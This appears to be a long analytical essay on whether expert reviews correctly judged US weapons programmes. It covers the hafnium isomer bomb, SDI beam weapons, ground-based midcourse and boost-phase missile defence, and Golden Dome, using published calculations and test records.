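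A chain reaction could have removed the need for a constant supply of X-rays. Each decaying nucleus gives off around ten gamma rays, so to sustain the reaction, on average at least one in ten would have to trigger another nucleus before an electron absorbed it. A larger lump of hafnium would let fewer gamma rays escape, but it would not change their relative chances of triggering a nucleus or being absorbed by an electron. Hsu, Talbert and Ward (2017) nevertheless argue in *The Creation and Destruction of Hf-178m2 Isomer by Neutron Interaction* that a large enough mass would sustain a chain reaction however small the cross-section. They consider the triggering dispute unsettled, but cite none of the Argonne papers and do not answer the objection about electrons.

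### The end of the money and the TRIP experiment

DARPA's failure to pay for an independent repeat of the experiment is harder to defend than its interest in a long shot. A Livermore report, *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, acknowledges that outsiders struggled to tell which side was right, and a programme manager could reasonably have wanted more evidence. But DARPA paid only experimenters who had taken part in the original work, as Weinberger (2008) points out in *Scary Things That Don't Exist*. Even DARPA's own internal review expressed grave doubts about their results.

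In early 2004, after two leading weapons scientists called DARPA's director, the agency postponed production and limited the programme to showing that triggering was real. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reproduces the reports in which committees of both houses of Congress rejected a request for $4 million. The House committee cited the failed attempts to repeat the result and was especially sceptical of research on production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. Congress cancelled DARPA's programme that year.

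The House committee had suggested that any further work belonged in the Energy Department's laboratories, and the department paid for one more test. McDaniel ran the test, called TRIP (Triggered Isomer Proof), at Brookhaven, although Zimmerman reports that all the reviewers had advised against it. The organisers invited the critics to suggest improvements, on the condition that they would accept triggering as real if the experimenters adopted these and still saw it. Zimmerman proposed computer-controlled runs, some with no target and some with ordinary hafnium, so that the experimenters could not adjust their instruments to favour the isomer. The organisers rejected all his suggestions.

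Khan later wrote that TRIP had been so successful that an evaluation board recommended further research. Nobody had published the results by 2007, when Zimmerman gave his account. A review panel met in May 2006, but Weinberger could not find out what it decided (*Superbomb*, 2006). She had heard that DARPA's director told the remaining believers to publish in a peer-reviewed journal if they wanted more money.

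JASON's 20-year limit ran out in 2019 without a hafnium weapon, so its negative verdict counts as correct. The Argonne experiments tested the physics and found no effect while the Pentagon was still interested, so this verdict had direct support before the cancellation, unlike the one on the Army's tank gun.

### Remote viewing and gravitational waves

The Argonne team could design a decisive test because Collins's claim included a number. US government research on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe a distant place without using the senses, had no such number. The American Institutes for Research evaluated the research for the CIA with the help of the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman. Both thought the laboratory scores were too high to be luck. Utts concluded that psychic ability was real, while Hyman replied that an unexplained excess of correct answers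 did not show what had caused it. They could agree about the statistics but disagree about what they meant because no theory specified how often a remote viewer should succeed or what would make the effect stronger.

JASON's 2008 study of high-frequency gravitational waves was a simpler case than hafnium. Established theory predicts how weak such waves would be, so the panel could reject the supposed threat by calculation. Theory gave a clear prediction for hafnium too, but a published measurement contradicted it, and the atom's electrons could conceivably have explained the discrepancy. JASON was therefore right to recommend a hafnium experiment, even though it expected a null result.

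## How well did physicists' verdicts on beam weapons hold up?

Nobody doubted that lasers and particle beams existed, whereas reviewers of the hafnium bomb disagreed about whether its underlying effect was real. The argument about beam weapons was over how much more powerful they had to become to stop a nuclear attack. It began on 23 March 1983, when President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. He warned that this might take until the end of the century or longer. His speech led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars.

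Its planners most wanted to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while the engines burn. The flame is easy to see, and a single hit can destroy as many as ten warheads because the missile has not yet released them. But the defender has to strike from space, over enemy territory, at a range of thousands of kilometres. Lasers were attractive because light covers such distances in about a hundredth of a second.

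### Counting the laser satellites

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote an early technical review, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He had full access to secret material but found he could make his case without it, because the main limits came from well-known physics.

One such limit is that even a perfect laser beam spreads. Its angle, in radians, is at least about 1.2 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the mirror that points it. A hydrogen fluoride laser, which gets its energy from a chemical reaction, emits infrared light at about 2.8 micrometres. With a 10-metre mirror, the angle is 1.2 × 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and the spot is about one metre wide at 3,000 kilometres. A 20-megawatt laser would put 2.5 kilowatts on each square centimetre of that spot. Carter estimated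 that a solid-fuelled missile, designed with a little care, could absorb about 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, so the laser would need four seconds to destroy it. (The faint edge of the beam reaches out to about two metres. Averaged over that whole disc, the figure drops to 0.6 kilowatts, but most of the energy falls near the centre.)

Carter then worked out how many such lasers a defence would need. At an average range of 2,000 kilometres, a laser needs 1.7 seconds for each missile. If a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and the defence loses the first 30, one laser can deal with about 90 missiles. The Soviet Union had 1,400, so if it launched them all at once, about 15 lasers would have to be within range. Because satellites cannot hover over the missile fields, only about one in 11 would be in the right place at any moment in Carter's arrangement, which brought the total to 160.

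| Assumption changed | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Soviet missiles burn slowly, like the existing SS-18 | 90 |
| Twice as many missiles | 320 |
| All missiles based in one region | 500 |
| Missiles shielded and spinning, so that they withstand six times the energy | 960 |
| Fast-burning missiles | 800–1,600 |
| Lasers 100 times brighter | 20–30 |

The Soviet Union controlled every assumption in the table except the last. In the early 1980s, the Pentagon's research agency estimated that 24 chemical lasers in low orbit could "significantly blunt" a Soviet attack, according to a document posted by the Reagan Library (2025). On Carter's standard assumptions, about two of the 24 would be in range, enough to destroy some 200 of the 1,400 missiles. The agency's number is believable for much brighter lasers or a more modest goal, but not for defending a whole country with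 the laser in Carter's example.

Fuel was another obstacle. Even near its maximum theoretical efficiency, a chemical laser would use more than a kilogram of chemicals for every megajoule it emitted. Carter allowed 300 megajoules per missile and concluded that a defence against 1,000 missiles would need perhaps 10 million kilograms of chemicals in orbit, or about 670 space shuttle loads.

He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence so remote that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He based this more on what the opponent could do than on the limits of the lasers. Every proposed defence had a known countermeasure, generally one that the Soviet Union could build with existing technology, and ballistic missile defence would not stop bombers or cruise missiles. He therefore avoided dwelling on how far the lasers fell short of what was required. He thought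 that statements such as "brightness must rise a millionfold" misled people into believing that the right laser would be enough for a working defence.

The Pentagon asked the Office of Technology Assessment to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The fullest account of what followed is Warner's hostile *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI. The office's director sent the paper and the Pentagon's critique to three reviewers: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief. All three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it. Warner calls them unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gives evidence only for Townes. A better reason to doubt their independence is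 that Carter, in his acknowledgements, thanks Kent for his help. The reviewers also gave their verdicts by telephone, so readers could not compare their reasoning with the Pentagon's.

### What the physicists' society measured

The American Physical Society set up its own study because physicists had disagreed so sharply about Reagan's speech. The study group's 16 members came from universities and industry, but also from the Air Force's laser laboratory, the Sandia weapons laboratory and the military academy at West Point. Its co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel, who, as Physics Today (1987) notes, was best known for inventing the carbon dioxide laser. The group saw secret data, and SDI officials checked the text before publication and removed a few passages, mainly about countermeasures.

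The study, published in April 1987, covered lasers and particle beams, along with the mirrors, sensors and power supplies they would need. It left out interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, did not examine in detail the software and communications that would run a battle, and did not estimate the cost.

*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, reports the group's unanimous conclusion that nobody yet had enough information to tell whether beam weapons could reach the performance that missile defence required. The group estimated that, even in the best circumstances, it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to learn enough for an informed decision. It also judged that no substantial beam weapon could be expected in a missile defence before 2000. It did not call the weapons impossible. Patel told reporters that the group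 had not said whether "it" would work "because we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

The group based this conclusion on a long list of gaps between what the weapons required and what the devices could do. An excimer laser, one of these devices, emits short pulses of ultraviolet light from an electrically excited gas. A free-electron laser makes light by sending a beam of electrons past a row of magnets. A neutral particle beam consists of fast hydrogen atoms, which fly straight through the Earth's magnetic field because they carry no charge.

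| Technology | Demonstrated by 1987 | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | 200 kW (later corrected to over 1 MW) | 20 MW | 100 times (corrected to 20) |
| Iodine laser | 5 kW | 500 MW, as the gap implies | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser | 10 kJ per pulse | 100 MJ per pulse | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, 1 micrometre | 1 MW peak | 100,000 to 1 million MW peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
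| Neutral particle beam | Enough energy per particle, but a hundredth of the current | Both at once | 100 times |
| Electron beam in a channel made by a laser | 95 m of travel | 1,000 km | About 10,000 times |
| Mirrors that correct for the atmosphere | Under 100 adjustable elements | Over 10,000 | At least 100 times |

Some of these are alternatives, so a defence would not have to close every gap. But any ground-based laser would also need the mirrors, and a more powerful beam makes them harder to build. The group therefore stressed that the improvements had to work together.

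The first row shows how much a gap can matter. With a 10-metre mirror at 3,000 kilometres, a 200-kilowatt laser delivers 25 watts per square centimetre, a hundredth of what the 20-megawatt laser does. It would need 400 seconds to deposit Carter's 10 kilojoules, by which time the missile's engines would have stopped. Carter thought heating this slow would probably not damage the missile anyway. A one-megawatt laser would take 80 seconds, so in a single attack it could destroy one missile but would run out of time before destroying a second.

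### An error that began with the censors

The 200-kilowatt figure in the summary's first numbered conclusion was wrong. The body of the report mentioned a laser of more than one megawatt. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore pointed out the contradiction to a group of Republican congressmen in May 1987. They asked how such distinguished physicists could have missed it.

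SDI officials were partly responsible for the error. Physics Today (1987) reports that an early draft had the right number, that the SDI office changed it during the secrecy review, and that the office later allowed the group to say "more than 1 MW". By then the two figures were in different parts of the text. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the co-chairmen called this a clerical error and reduced the gap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. They added that the design of the record-setting laser could not be made much more powerful, and that nobody had demonstrated a design that could. The group can still be blamed for not noticing that its summary and its text disagreed by a factor of five.

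Canavan argued that the true gap was smaller still. He and Wood held that a 5-megawatt laser with a 4-metre mirror would be very effective against the missiles the Soviet Union then had, so existing lasers were within a factor of three of what was needed. Carter's formula shows how they and the APS group could reach such different conclusions. At 1,000 kilometres, the range Canavan preferred, their laser delivers 0.9 kilowatts per square centimetre over a spot 84 centimetres wide. Carter thought that the large liquid-fuelled Soviet missiles of the time might fail at 1 kilojoule per square centimetre, which would take about one second. The APS group assumed a range of 2,000 kilometres and future missiles with protective coatings. If those missiles can absorb 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, the same laser needs 44 seconds for each.

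The APS assumption about coatings was the better one for judging a defence that would take more than ten years to build, because the Soviet Union would have had the same years to protect its missiles. Canavan replied that a coating adds weight, and calculated that a coated missile could carry only 30 to 50 per cent of its warheads. The co-chairmen accepted his method but used a coating half as thick, and got 60 to 70 per cent. On either figure, the threat of lasers alone would have reduced the number of warheads each Soviet missile carried. But the Soviet Union could have made up the loss by building more missiles, and Carter's table shows how that would have affected the number of satellites.

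Canavan also argued for small lasers. In his analysis, the number of satellites needed falls only with the square root of each laser's brightness, while the mass of each satellite rises in direct proportion to it. Lasers a quarter as bright would require twice as many satellites, each with a quarter of the mass, so the fleet would weigh half as much. The co-chairmen replied that such a fleet would have to fly low, where it would be easiest to attack. Canavan's calculation doesn't address that objection, because it includes only the satellites needed to shoot down missiles and leaves out those the enemy would destroy first.

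### A factor of 160

Wood and Canavan accused the APS group of overstating the power of an excimer laser by a factor of 160. The group's figure was a billion watts, and theirs was 6 million. But Canavan divided the work among ten lasers and compared one of them with the single large laser in the APS study. Comparing total power instead reduces the factor to about 16.

The remaining factor of about 16 comes from the size of the spot. Canavan used an equation from the APS report that gave a radius of 10 centimetres. At 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, a spot of that size needs 1.6 megajoules on the target, or about 6 from the laser to allow for losses on the way. The co-chairmen explained that the equation gave the smallest spot for a valid laboratory test. A real beam would have to cross the atmosphere and bounce off at least two mirrors in space, and they expected its spot to be at least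 30 centimetres to a metre wide. That meant at least 25 megajoules on the target and 100 from the laser. Canavan had applied the equation to something it did not describe, so the APS group had the stronger case on this point.

The critics did better on neutral particle beams. The APS summary put the power needed for particle accelerators in space at a billion watts, while Wood and Canavan calculated 30 million. The co-chairmen then reworded the conclusion and estimated 200 million, with a range from 100 million to a billion. Canavan conceded that using the group's figure for particle energy would raise his estimate to 80 million. This narrowed the gap between the two sides' estimates from a factor of more than 30 to a factor of 2.5.

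Wood and Canavan's most serious charge was that all the errors they had found made defence look harder. The group's own corrections give this some support. They cut the gap for chemical lasers from 100 to 20, the power for particle beams by a factor of five, and the estimate of a satellite's everyday electricity use from 100–700 kilowatts to around 100. Wood and Canavan suggested that the physicists had expected missile defence to be very difficult and had stopped checking when their results agreed. This is plausible, and any panel whose members broadly share an intuition runs the same risk.

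Opponents of SDI outside the panel made similar mistakes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published too high a count of laser satellites and had to lower it. According to Canavan, it also claimed that neutral particle beams could not reach below 200 to 300 kilometres, whereas the APS group put the limit at about 120.

The corrections did not change the conclusion, because a laser that has to become 20 times more powerful, in a design nobody has yet demonstrated, is still far from being a weapon.

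### The decade, and the politics

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) collects responses from the office that ran the programme and from its supporters. The office praised the technical chapters and found no new problems in them, but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It thought the necessary technologies could be ready for a decision on full-scale development in the 1990s. It also listed progress since the study, such as a free-electron laser whose wavelength had become 800 times shorter. This was a real achievement, but the office gave no figure for the laser's power, and the APS group had warned that the difficult part was combining short wavelengths with high power.

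The office had a stronger objection to the ten-year estimate. The requirement gaps came from measurements and equations, but the estimate was an informed guess that no calculation in the report supported. Petras Avizonis, a member of the group from the Air Force's laser laboratory, agreed. He told a newspaper that a single figure for such different technologies was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation and that some might take longer and others much less. He also stressed that the group had found no law of nature that ruled the weapons out.

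The critics largely shared this guess. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Holmes (1987) said that SDI scientists had long expected some beam weapons to take at least ten years. Wood and Canavan wrote that the decade came "as no surprise". Holmes still thought the lack of support for the timetable was perhaps the study's most serious flaw. He also complained that the study ignored interceptors, which supporters hoped to deploy first. That was a fair warning to anyone who read the study as a verdict on SDI as a whole. His claim that it contained no serious analysis of the Soviet threat was less fair, since it has a chapter on Soviet missiles and their possible countermeasures and another on whether the defence would survive an attack.

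The society's governing council encouraged the broader reading on 24 April, the day after the study's release, by declaring that there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components". Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who then chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, called this a political declaration and compared the society's conduct with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. The comparison was absurd, but milder critics disliked the council's timing. A physicist who had led an earlier APS study, on nuclear reactor accidents, wrote in Physics Today that a political statement issued so soon "tends to downgrade the report itself".

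Wood and Canavan also attacked the society's review of the study. The society had relied on a committee of six eminent physicists and had not sought anonymous peer review or technical comments from the SDI office. Such comments might well have caught the 200-kilowatt error. But Wood and Canavan overstated their case when they said that none of the six had ever worked on the military uses of beams. Townes, one of the six, had studied lasers as anti-missile weapons in the early 1960s, as had Bloembergen, according to the American Institute of Physics (2018). Townes had also been one of the three reviewers who defended Carter's paper, so the two reviews were less independent of each other than they looked.

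### The X-ray laser

The most secret of the proposed weapons was a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The explosion would heat thin rods, which would emit intense beams of X-rays just before vaporising. Livermore was developing the laser under the name Excalibur.

Carter could not publish the X-ray laser's measured performance, so he calculated the best that any such laser could do. No mirror can focus these X-rays, so only the shape of the rod gives the beam a direction. A thinner rod makes a narrower beam until diffraction, the natural spreading of waves, begins to widen it again. For a rod five metres long and a wavelength of one nanometre, a width of 0.06 millimetres gives the narrowest beam, 20 microradians. If a few per cent of the energy of a one-megaton bomb went into that beam, it would deliver about 300 kilojoules per square centimetre over a spot 200 metres wide at a distance of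 10,000 kilometres, and Carter thought 20 kilojoules per square centimetre would wreck a missile.

A perfect X-ray laser would have been a powerful weapon, but the atmosphere would have stopped its beam. Carter assumed that missiles were safe below about 80 kilometres, and studies for the Pentagon had found that a fast-burning missile could finish its boost phase at 80 to 90 kilometres, leaving the laser little or no time to hit it during boost. Each laser would also destroy itself when it fired, and only a fraction of those in low orbit would be in range at any time, so the United States would need roughly one for every Soviet missile. By assessing a perfect laser, Carter could give readers a firm verdict on a secret device, because the limits of the ideal version also apply to the real one.

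The APS group could say less about the X-ray laser. It accepted that Livermore had demonstrated one, but added that nobody had proved that a militarily useful one was possible. In support it cited a 1985 *Science* article, "Experts Cast Doubt on X-Ray Lasers", which quoted a senior Livermore official. Some weapons scientists suspected that the instruments in the underground tests had made the laser seem brighter than it was. Wood and Canavan said another of the group's references had "missed the mark", but they could not make public the measurements that would have settled the matter. Outsiders had been able to test the hafnium claim at Argonne, but only a government could repeat the X-ray laser experiment, because it required a nuclear explosion.

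### Scoring the verdicts

SDI never deployed a beam weapon, and no country has used one to stop a long-range missile. The APS group was right that none could be expected before 2000, and Carter's judgement that a near-perfect defence was remote has held up so far. The SDI office hoped for a decision on full-scale development in the 1990s, and Wood and Canavan told the congressmen that the chances of an effective missile defence within a decade, at moderate cost, were "quite reasonable". Both forecasts proved too optimistic, though Wood and Canavan's was vague enough to leave them some room.

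It is unlikely that the reviews' predictions came true mainly because the reviews discouraged Congress from paying for the research. SDI's managers had begun to favour interceptors over beams while the APS study was still under way. The Airborne Laser, a later programme that went ahead, also provides evidence. It put an iodine laser, the type for which the APS group had found a gap of at least 100,000-fold, on a Boeing 747. By 2010 the laser had reached about a megawatt, some 200 times the 5 kilowatts of 1987, and in a test that February it destroyed a ballistic missile in its boost phase.

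That success confirmed Avizonis's point that no law of nature stood in the way, but it did not produce a useful weapon. Defence Secretary Robert Gates had told Congress in 2009 that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful for the aircraft to fire from a reasonable distance. Otherwise it would have to circle close to the launch site, inside enemy airspace. Engineers still faced this power shortfall after more than two decades of work, with a different laser and a shorter range than the APS group had considered. The Pentagon ended the programme in 2011.

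Lasers have done much better against small targets nearby. In December 2025 the Israeli military received Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts for use against drones and rockets at ranges of a few kilometres. It has a tenth of the power that American chemical lasers had reached by 1987. If air and vibration spread its beam to a spot 10 centimetres wide, it would still deliver 1.3 kilowatts per square centimetre, nearly as much as Carter's 20-megawatt laser would deliver at 4,000 kilometres. The shorter range would let Iron Beam come close to that intensity with 1/200 of the power, and a drone is also easier to damage than a hardened missile.

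Iron Beam's combat record is harder to establish. In the essay on military optimism, Lin states that no battlefield kill by a laser is documented. Israel's defence ministry, however, announced in May 2025 that prototype lasers had already shot down dozens of threats during the war that began in 2023. Both statements can be true if "documented" means that outsiders can check the evidence, since the count comes from the ministry itself. The prototypes were also less powerful than the Iron Beam system delivered that December, so their record can't be counted as Iron Beam's. The delivery shows that a finished laser weapon exists (TRL 8), but the claim that lasers have been proven in real operations (TRL 9) rests on the ministry's account.

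The APS group was not asked about drones or short-range rockets, so its study did not misjudge Iron Beam. But a reader who took the study to mean that laser weapons were decades away from any use would have underestimated what a 100-kilowatt laser could do. Iron Beam also combines the output of electrically powered fibre lasers, which the group did not examine. Carter had allowed for both new technology and other uses. He expected that a review a few years later might find "a new family" of beam weapons receiving attention, and he wrote that potent beam weapons would certainly appear for other missions, including attacks on aircraft and satellites, even if they never stopped a long-range missile. He gave no date, so his prediction could hardly have been proved wrong quickly, but it was right about short-range air defence.

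## Were reviews right about missile defence and hypersonic missiles as whole systems?

Besides a laser or rocket that can destroy a missile, a missile defence needs sensors to find the missile, a way to pick out the warhead, enough interceptors for everything that arrives, and time to use them. Safeguard, which grew out of the 1960s Nike-X design, was the US Army's first operational defence against long-range missiles. Parts of Safeguard worked, and its nuclear-tipped interceptors had done well in tests over the Pacific. The army brought its only site, in North Dakota, into full operation on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the army shut it down within months. The site had only about 100 interceptors, while the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each missile, and a few early hits on the radars would have left the interceptors without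 guidance.

The United States has spent more than $400 billion (in 2020 dollars) on ballistic missile defence since 1957, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Several expert panels have reviewed parts of that effort. The Pentagon went ahead with one system they criticised, so its test record can be compared with their verdicts.

### Decoys, salvos and time

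That system is Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by steering into it during the midcourse phase, the 20 to 30 minutes when a warhead from North Korea would coast through space.

Midcourse gives the defender the most time, but decoys also work well in this phase. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. Every object appears to the kill vehicle's sensor as a point of light until a few seconds before impact. An attacker could also explode a one-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Earth. This would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and some of the defence's radars could not track anything behind it.

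GMD's interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the 2025 study. At that rate, if failures are independent, the chance that four interceptors fired at one warhead would all miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and have about a two in three chance of stopping every warhead. This calculation is too pessimistic in that later tests went better than the average, but much too optimistic in that interceptors can fail for the same reason. If all four share a design fault or chase the same decoy balloon, firing four is no better than firing one. And if a single missile released ten convincing balloons beside its warhead, firing four interceptors at each of the 11 objects would use up all 44.

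How good a defence has to be depends on what the missiles carry. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies stopped perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets and did little damage, so the defenders could reasonably call the defence a success, but it would have been a catastrophe if those warheads had been nuclear.

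The 2025 group uses such cases to argue that success against shorter-range missiles proves little about defence against long-range ones. The argument is sound, but the group is unfair to Israel's Iron Dome when it notes that the system stops only 40 to 45 per cent of the rockets launched at the area it defends. That figure counts rockets that Iron Dome does not try to stop because they are going to land in open country. It destroys 80 to 90 per cent of those it engages.

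### The warnings about GMD

In 1998 a panel under General Larry Welch reviewed the missile defence programme for the Pentagon office that ran it. The panel found no coherent or realistic plan, called the programme a "rush to failure" and recommended restructuring it. The panel was judging the programme's management, and its best-known conclusion contained no number that anyone could check later.

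In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to deploy a missile defence by 2004. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual "fly before you buy" rule and installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed any intercept test. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, then made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle. It cancelled one of them in 2019, after its cost had tripled. Defence officials blamed the imposed schedule for many of the faults. Welch's panel had reviewed an earlier plan, so its warning was not strictly a forecast about GMD, but it had identified this cause four years before Bush set the deadline.

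Later panels focused on decoys. Congress asked JASON to study how well the defence could tell warheads from other objects, and JASON delivered its report in 2010. The agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary, in which JASON recommended giving outside scientists full access so they could challenge the programme. The Defense Science Board also warned in 2011 that success depended on finding the warhead among the debris and decoys.

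The most thorough of these reviews came from the National Research Council in 2012. Congress had ordered it, and the committee saw classified data. It judged GMD "deficient with respect to all its fundamental precepts of a cost-effective defense". The committee wanted to replace the system with new interceptors and a chain of high-resolution radars that could watch the warhead for most of its flight, so that defenders could fire, check the result and fire again. The Pentagon instead kept the old system and improved it piece by piece, adding a longer-wavelength radar in Alaska and ordering a new interceptor. The committee's diagnosis has held up, because GMD still cannot reliably pick out a warhead. Whether its remedy would work is not yet known, since nobody has built it.

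The APS studied missile defence again in 2022. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) describes how 13 physicists and policy experts examined whether current or planned systems could stop a small North Korean attack. Unlike the society's 1987 group on beam weapons, they did little technical analysis of their own and relied on public documents, including audits, the Pentagon's test reports and the 2012 study. They concluded that the defence's capabilities were low and would probably stay low for 15 years. The 2025 report revises this study and defines the attack as either one missile or ten fired in quick succession.

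The Missile Defense Agency replied that recent tests had succeeded in "operationally realistic scenarios", but the physicists had better evidence. Testers timed every successful intercept so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles at once.

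The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. The Pentagon's test office wrote in 2024 that GMD had shown it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, and the physicists allow that it may have some capability against such an attack. They disagree mainly about what North Korea would send. North Korea has not shown advanced decoys on a long-range missile, though US intelligence believes it has probably developed countermeasures. The APS group also set a very high standard, since one of its leaders, James Wells, wanted assurance that millions of people would not die. A defence that fell short of that standard could still make an attacker hesitate, but the group chose not to assess this benefit.

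It is "not yet known" whether the group's 15-year forecast is right, and more evidence is arriving slowly. Lamb still counted only 20 intercept tests in *"Golden Dome": A Scientific and Technical Assessment* (April 2026). By comparison, the US Navy fires its Trident missile about five times a year.

### Hitting the missile while it climbs

A defender who hits a missile in its boost phase avoids most midcourse decoys. In July 2003 an APS group published a 476-page study of whether this was practical with the Airborne Laser or with interceptors based on land, at sea, in the air or in orbit. The group used unclassified sources and took two years, partly because it had to do much of the research itself. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reports that some congressional staff thought the study came too late, because the president had already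 asked for more than $600 million for boost-phase work.

Time was the main obstacle. An interceptor would have less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuelled missile and less than 120 to reach a solid-fuelled one, which burns faster. The group thought very fast interceptors might stop liquid-fuelled missiles, but found none of the concepts viable against solid-fuelled ones for the foreseeable future. It saw no way to deploy an effective boost-phase defence within ten years. A defence in orbit would need a thousand or more interceptors to stop one missile. The Missile Defense Agency said it remained confident in the technology.

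The ten years ended in 2013 with no such defence in place, so the study's negative verdict counts as correct. But the study may have contributed to that outcome. Frederick Lamb, the Illinois physicist who co-chaired it, believes it drew sceptical attention to programmes that the government later cancelled. The 2012 committee also advised the Pentagon to spend nothing more on boost-phase defence.

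Missiles that North Korea built after 2003 give better support for the 2003 verdict, because they show that the group was right to distinguish between liquid-fuelled and solid-fuelled missiles. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, longer than the 240 seconds that the 2003 group had assumed. The 2025 group calculated that an interceptor reaching 5 kilometres per second could defend Boston against it, if the defenders fired immediately from a strip of sea off the North Korean coast. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, and an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch. If it were launched from the north of the country, no safe base would be close enough.

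These reviews are less independent than one might expect from their number. Lamb led the APS studies of 2003, 2022 and 2025. Two other members of the 2025 group had also worked on the 2003 study, and one of them had served on the 2012 committee. But the 2025 group did revise some figures in the defence's favour, allowing for slower-burning missiles, lighter interceptors and much cheaper launches.

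### How many interceptors in orbit?

Interceptors in orbit don't need a base near North Korea, but most of them would be out of range at any given moment, as with the laser satellites in Carter's calculation.

A rough calculation shows how far an interceptor can travel in time to hit a Hwasong-18. Sensors need about 30 seconds to detect the launch and another 15 to work out the missile's course. If commanders take 30 seconds to decide whether it is an attack, the interceptor launches 75 seconds after the missile does. The APS group estimated that the last useful moment for a hit is 165 seconds after the missile's launch, assuming the defence does not cover Alaska or the northernmost cities. That leaves 90 seconds, in which an interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometres per second can travel about 280 kilometres.

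A circle with that radius covers about 246,000 square kilometres, and a satellite moving at nearly 8 kilometres per second crosses it in little more than a minute. Orbits that reach 45 degrees north and south pass over 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, or 361 million square kilometres. Dividing the second area by the first gives about 1,500 interceptors, which would keep an average of one within reach. If they were scattered at random, though, none would be within reach 37 per cent of the time. The APS group wanted at least one within reach at all times, and its more detailed method gave 3,600. *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications* (Lamb, 2026) gives 4,000.

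Each interceptor can be used only once, and others take about 200 seconds to move into place. Ten missiles launched together therefore require ten times as many interceptors as one missile, or about 40,000. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions. The first four rows come from the APS study of 2025 and the last from Lamb's April assessment.

| Assumptions | One missile | Ten at once |
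|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled missile, no time to decide | 400 | 4,000 |
| Liquid-fuelled missile, 30 seconds to decide | 500 | 5,500 |
| Solid-fuelled missile, no time to decide | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Solid-fuelled missile, 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Solid-fuelled missile from any launch site, faster interceptors | 6,000 | 60,000 |

All these totals assume that every interceptor works and hits. Anyone who wants two shots at each missile has to double them.

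### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, was to include boost-phase interceptors in orbit. Trump said it would be fully operational before his term ended. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the programme on both grounds.

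*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) is the most useful critique for locating the disagreement, because it uses a formula from supporters of missile defence. Gregory Canavan, the Los Alamos physicist who had attacked the 1987 APS study, published the formula with Edward Teller in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles. Much as in the calculation above, the number of interceptors depends on the square of the distance each can cover in time.

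Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds for the Soviet SS-18 missile to climb and release its warheads. Using data from a civilian space rocket based on the SS-18, Lair and colleagues calculated that the missile's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. They added 100 seconds for it to release most of its warheads, for a total of about 350 seconds. If the interceptors leave 30 seconds after the missile, cutting the time from 600 seconds to 350 roughly triples the number of interceptors needed.

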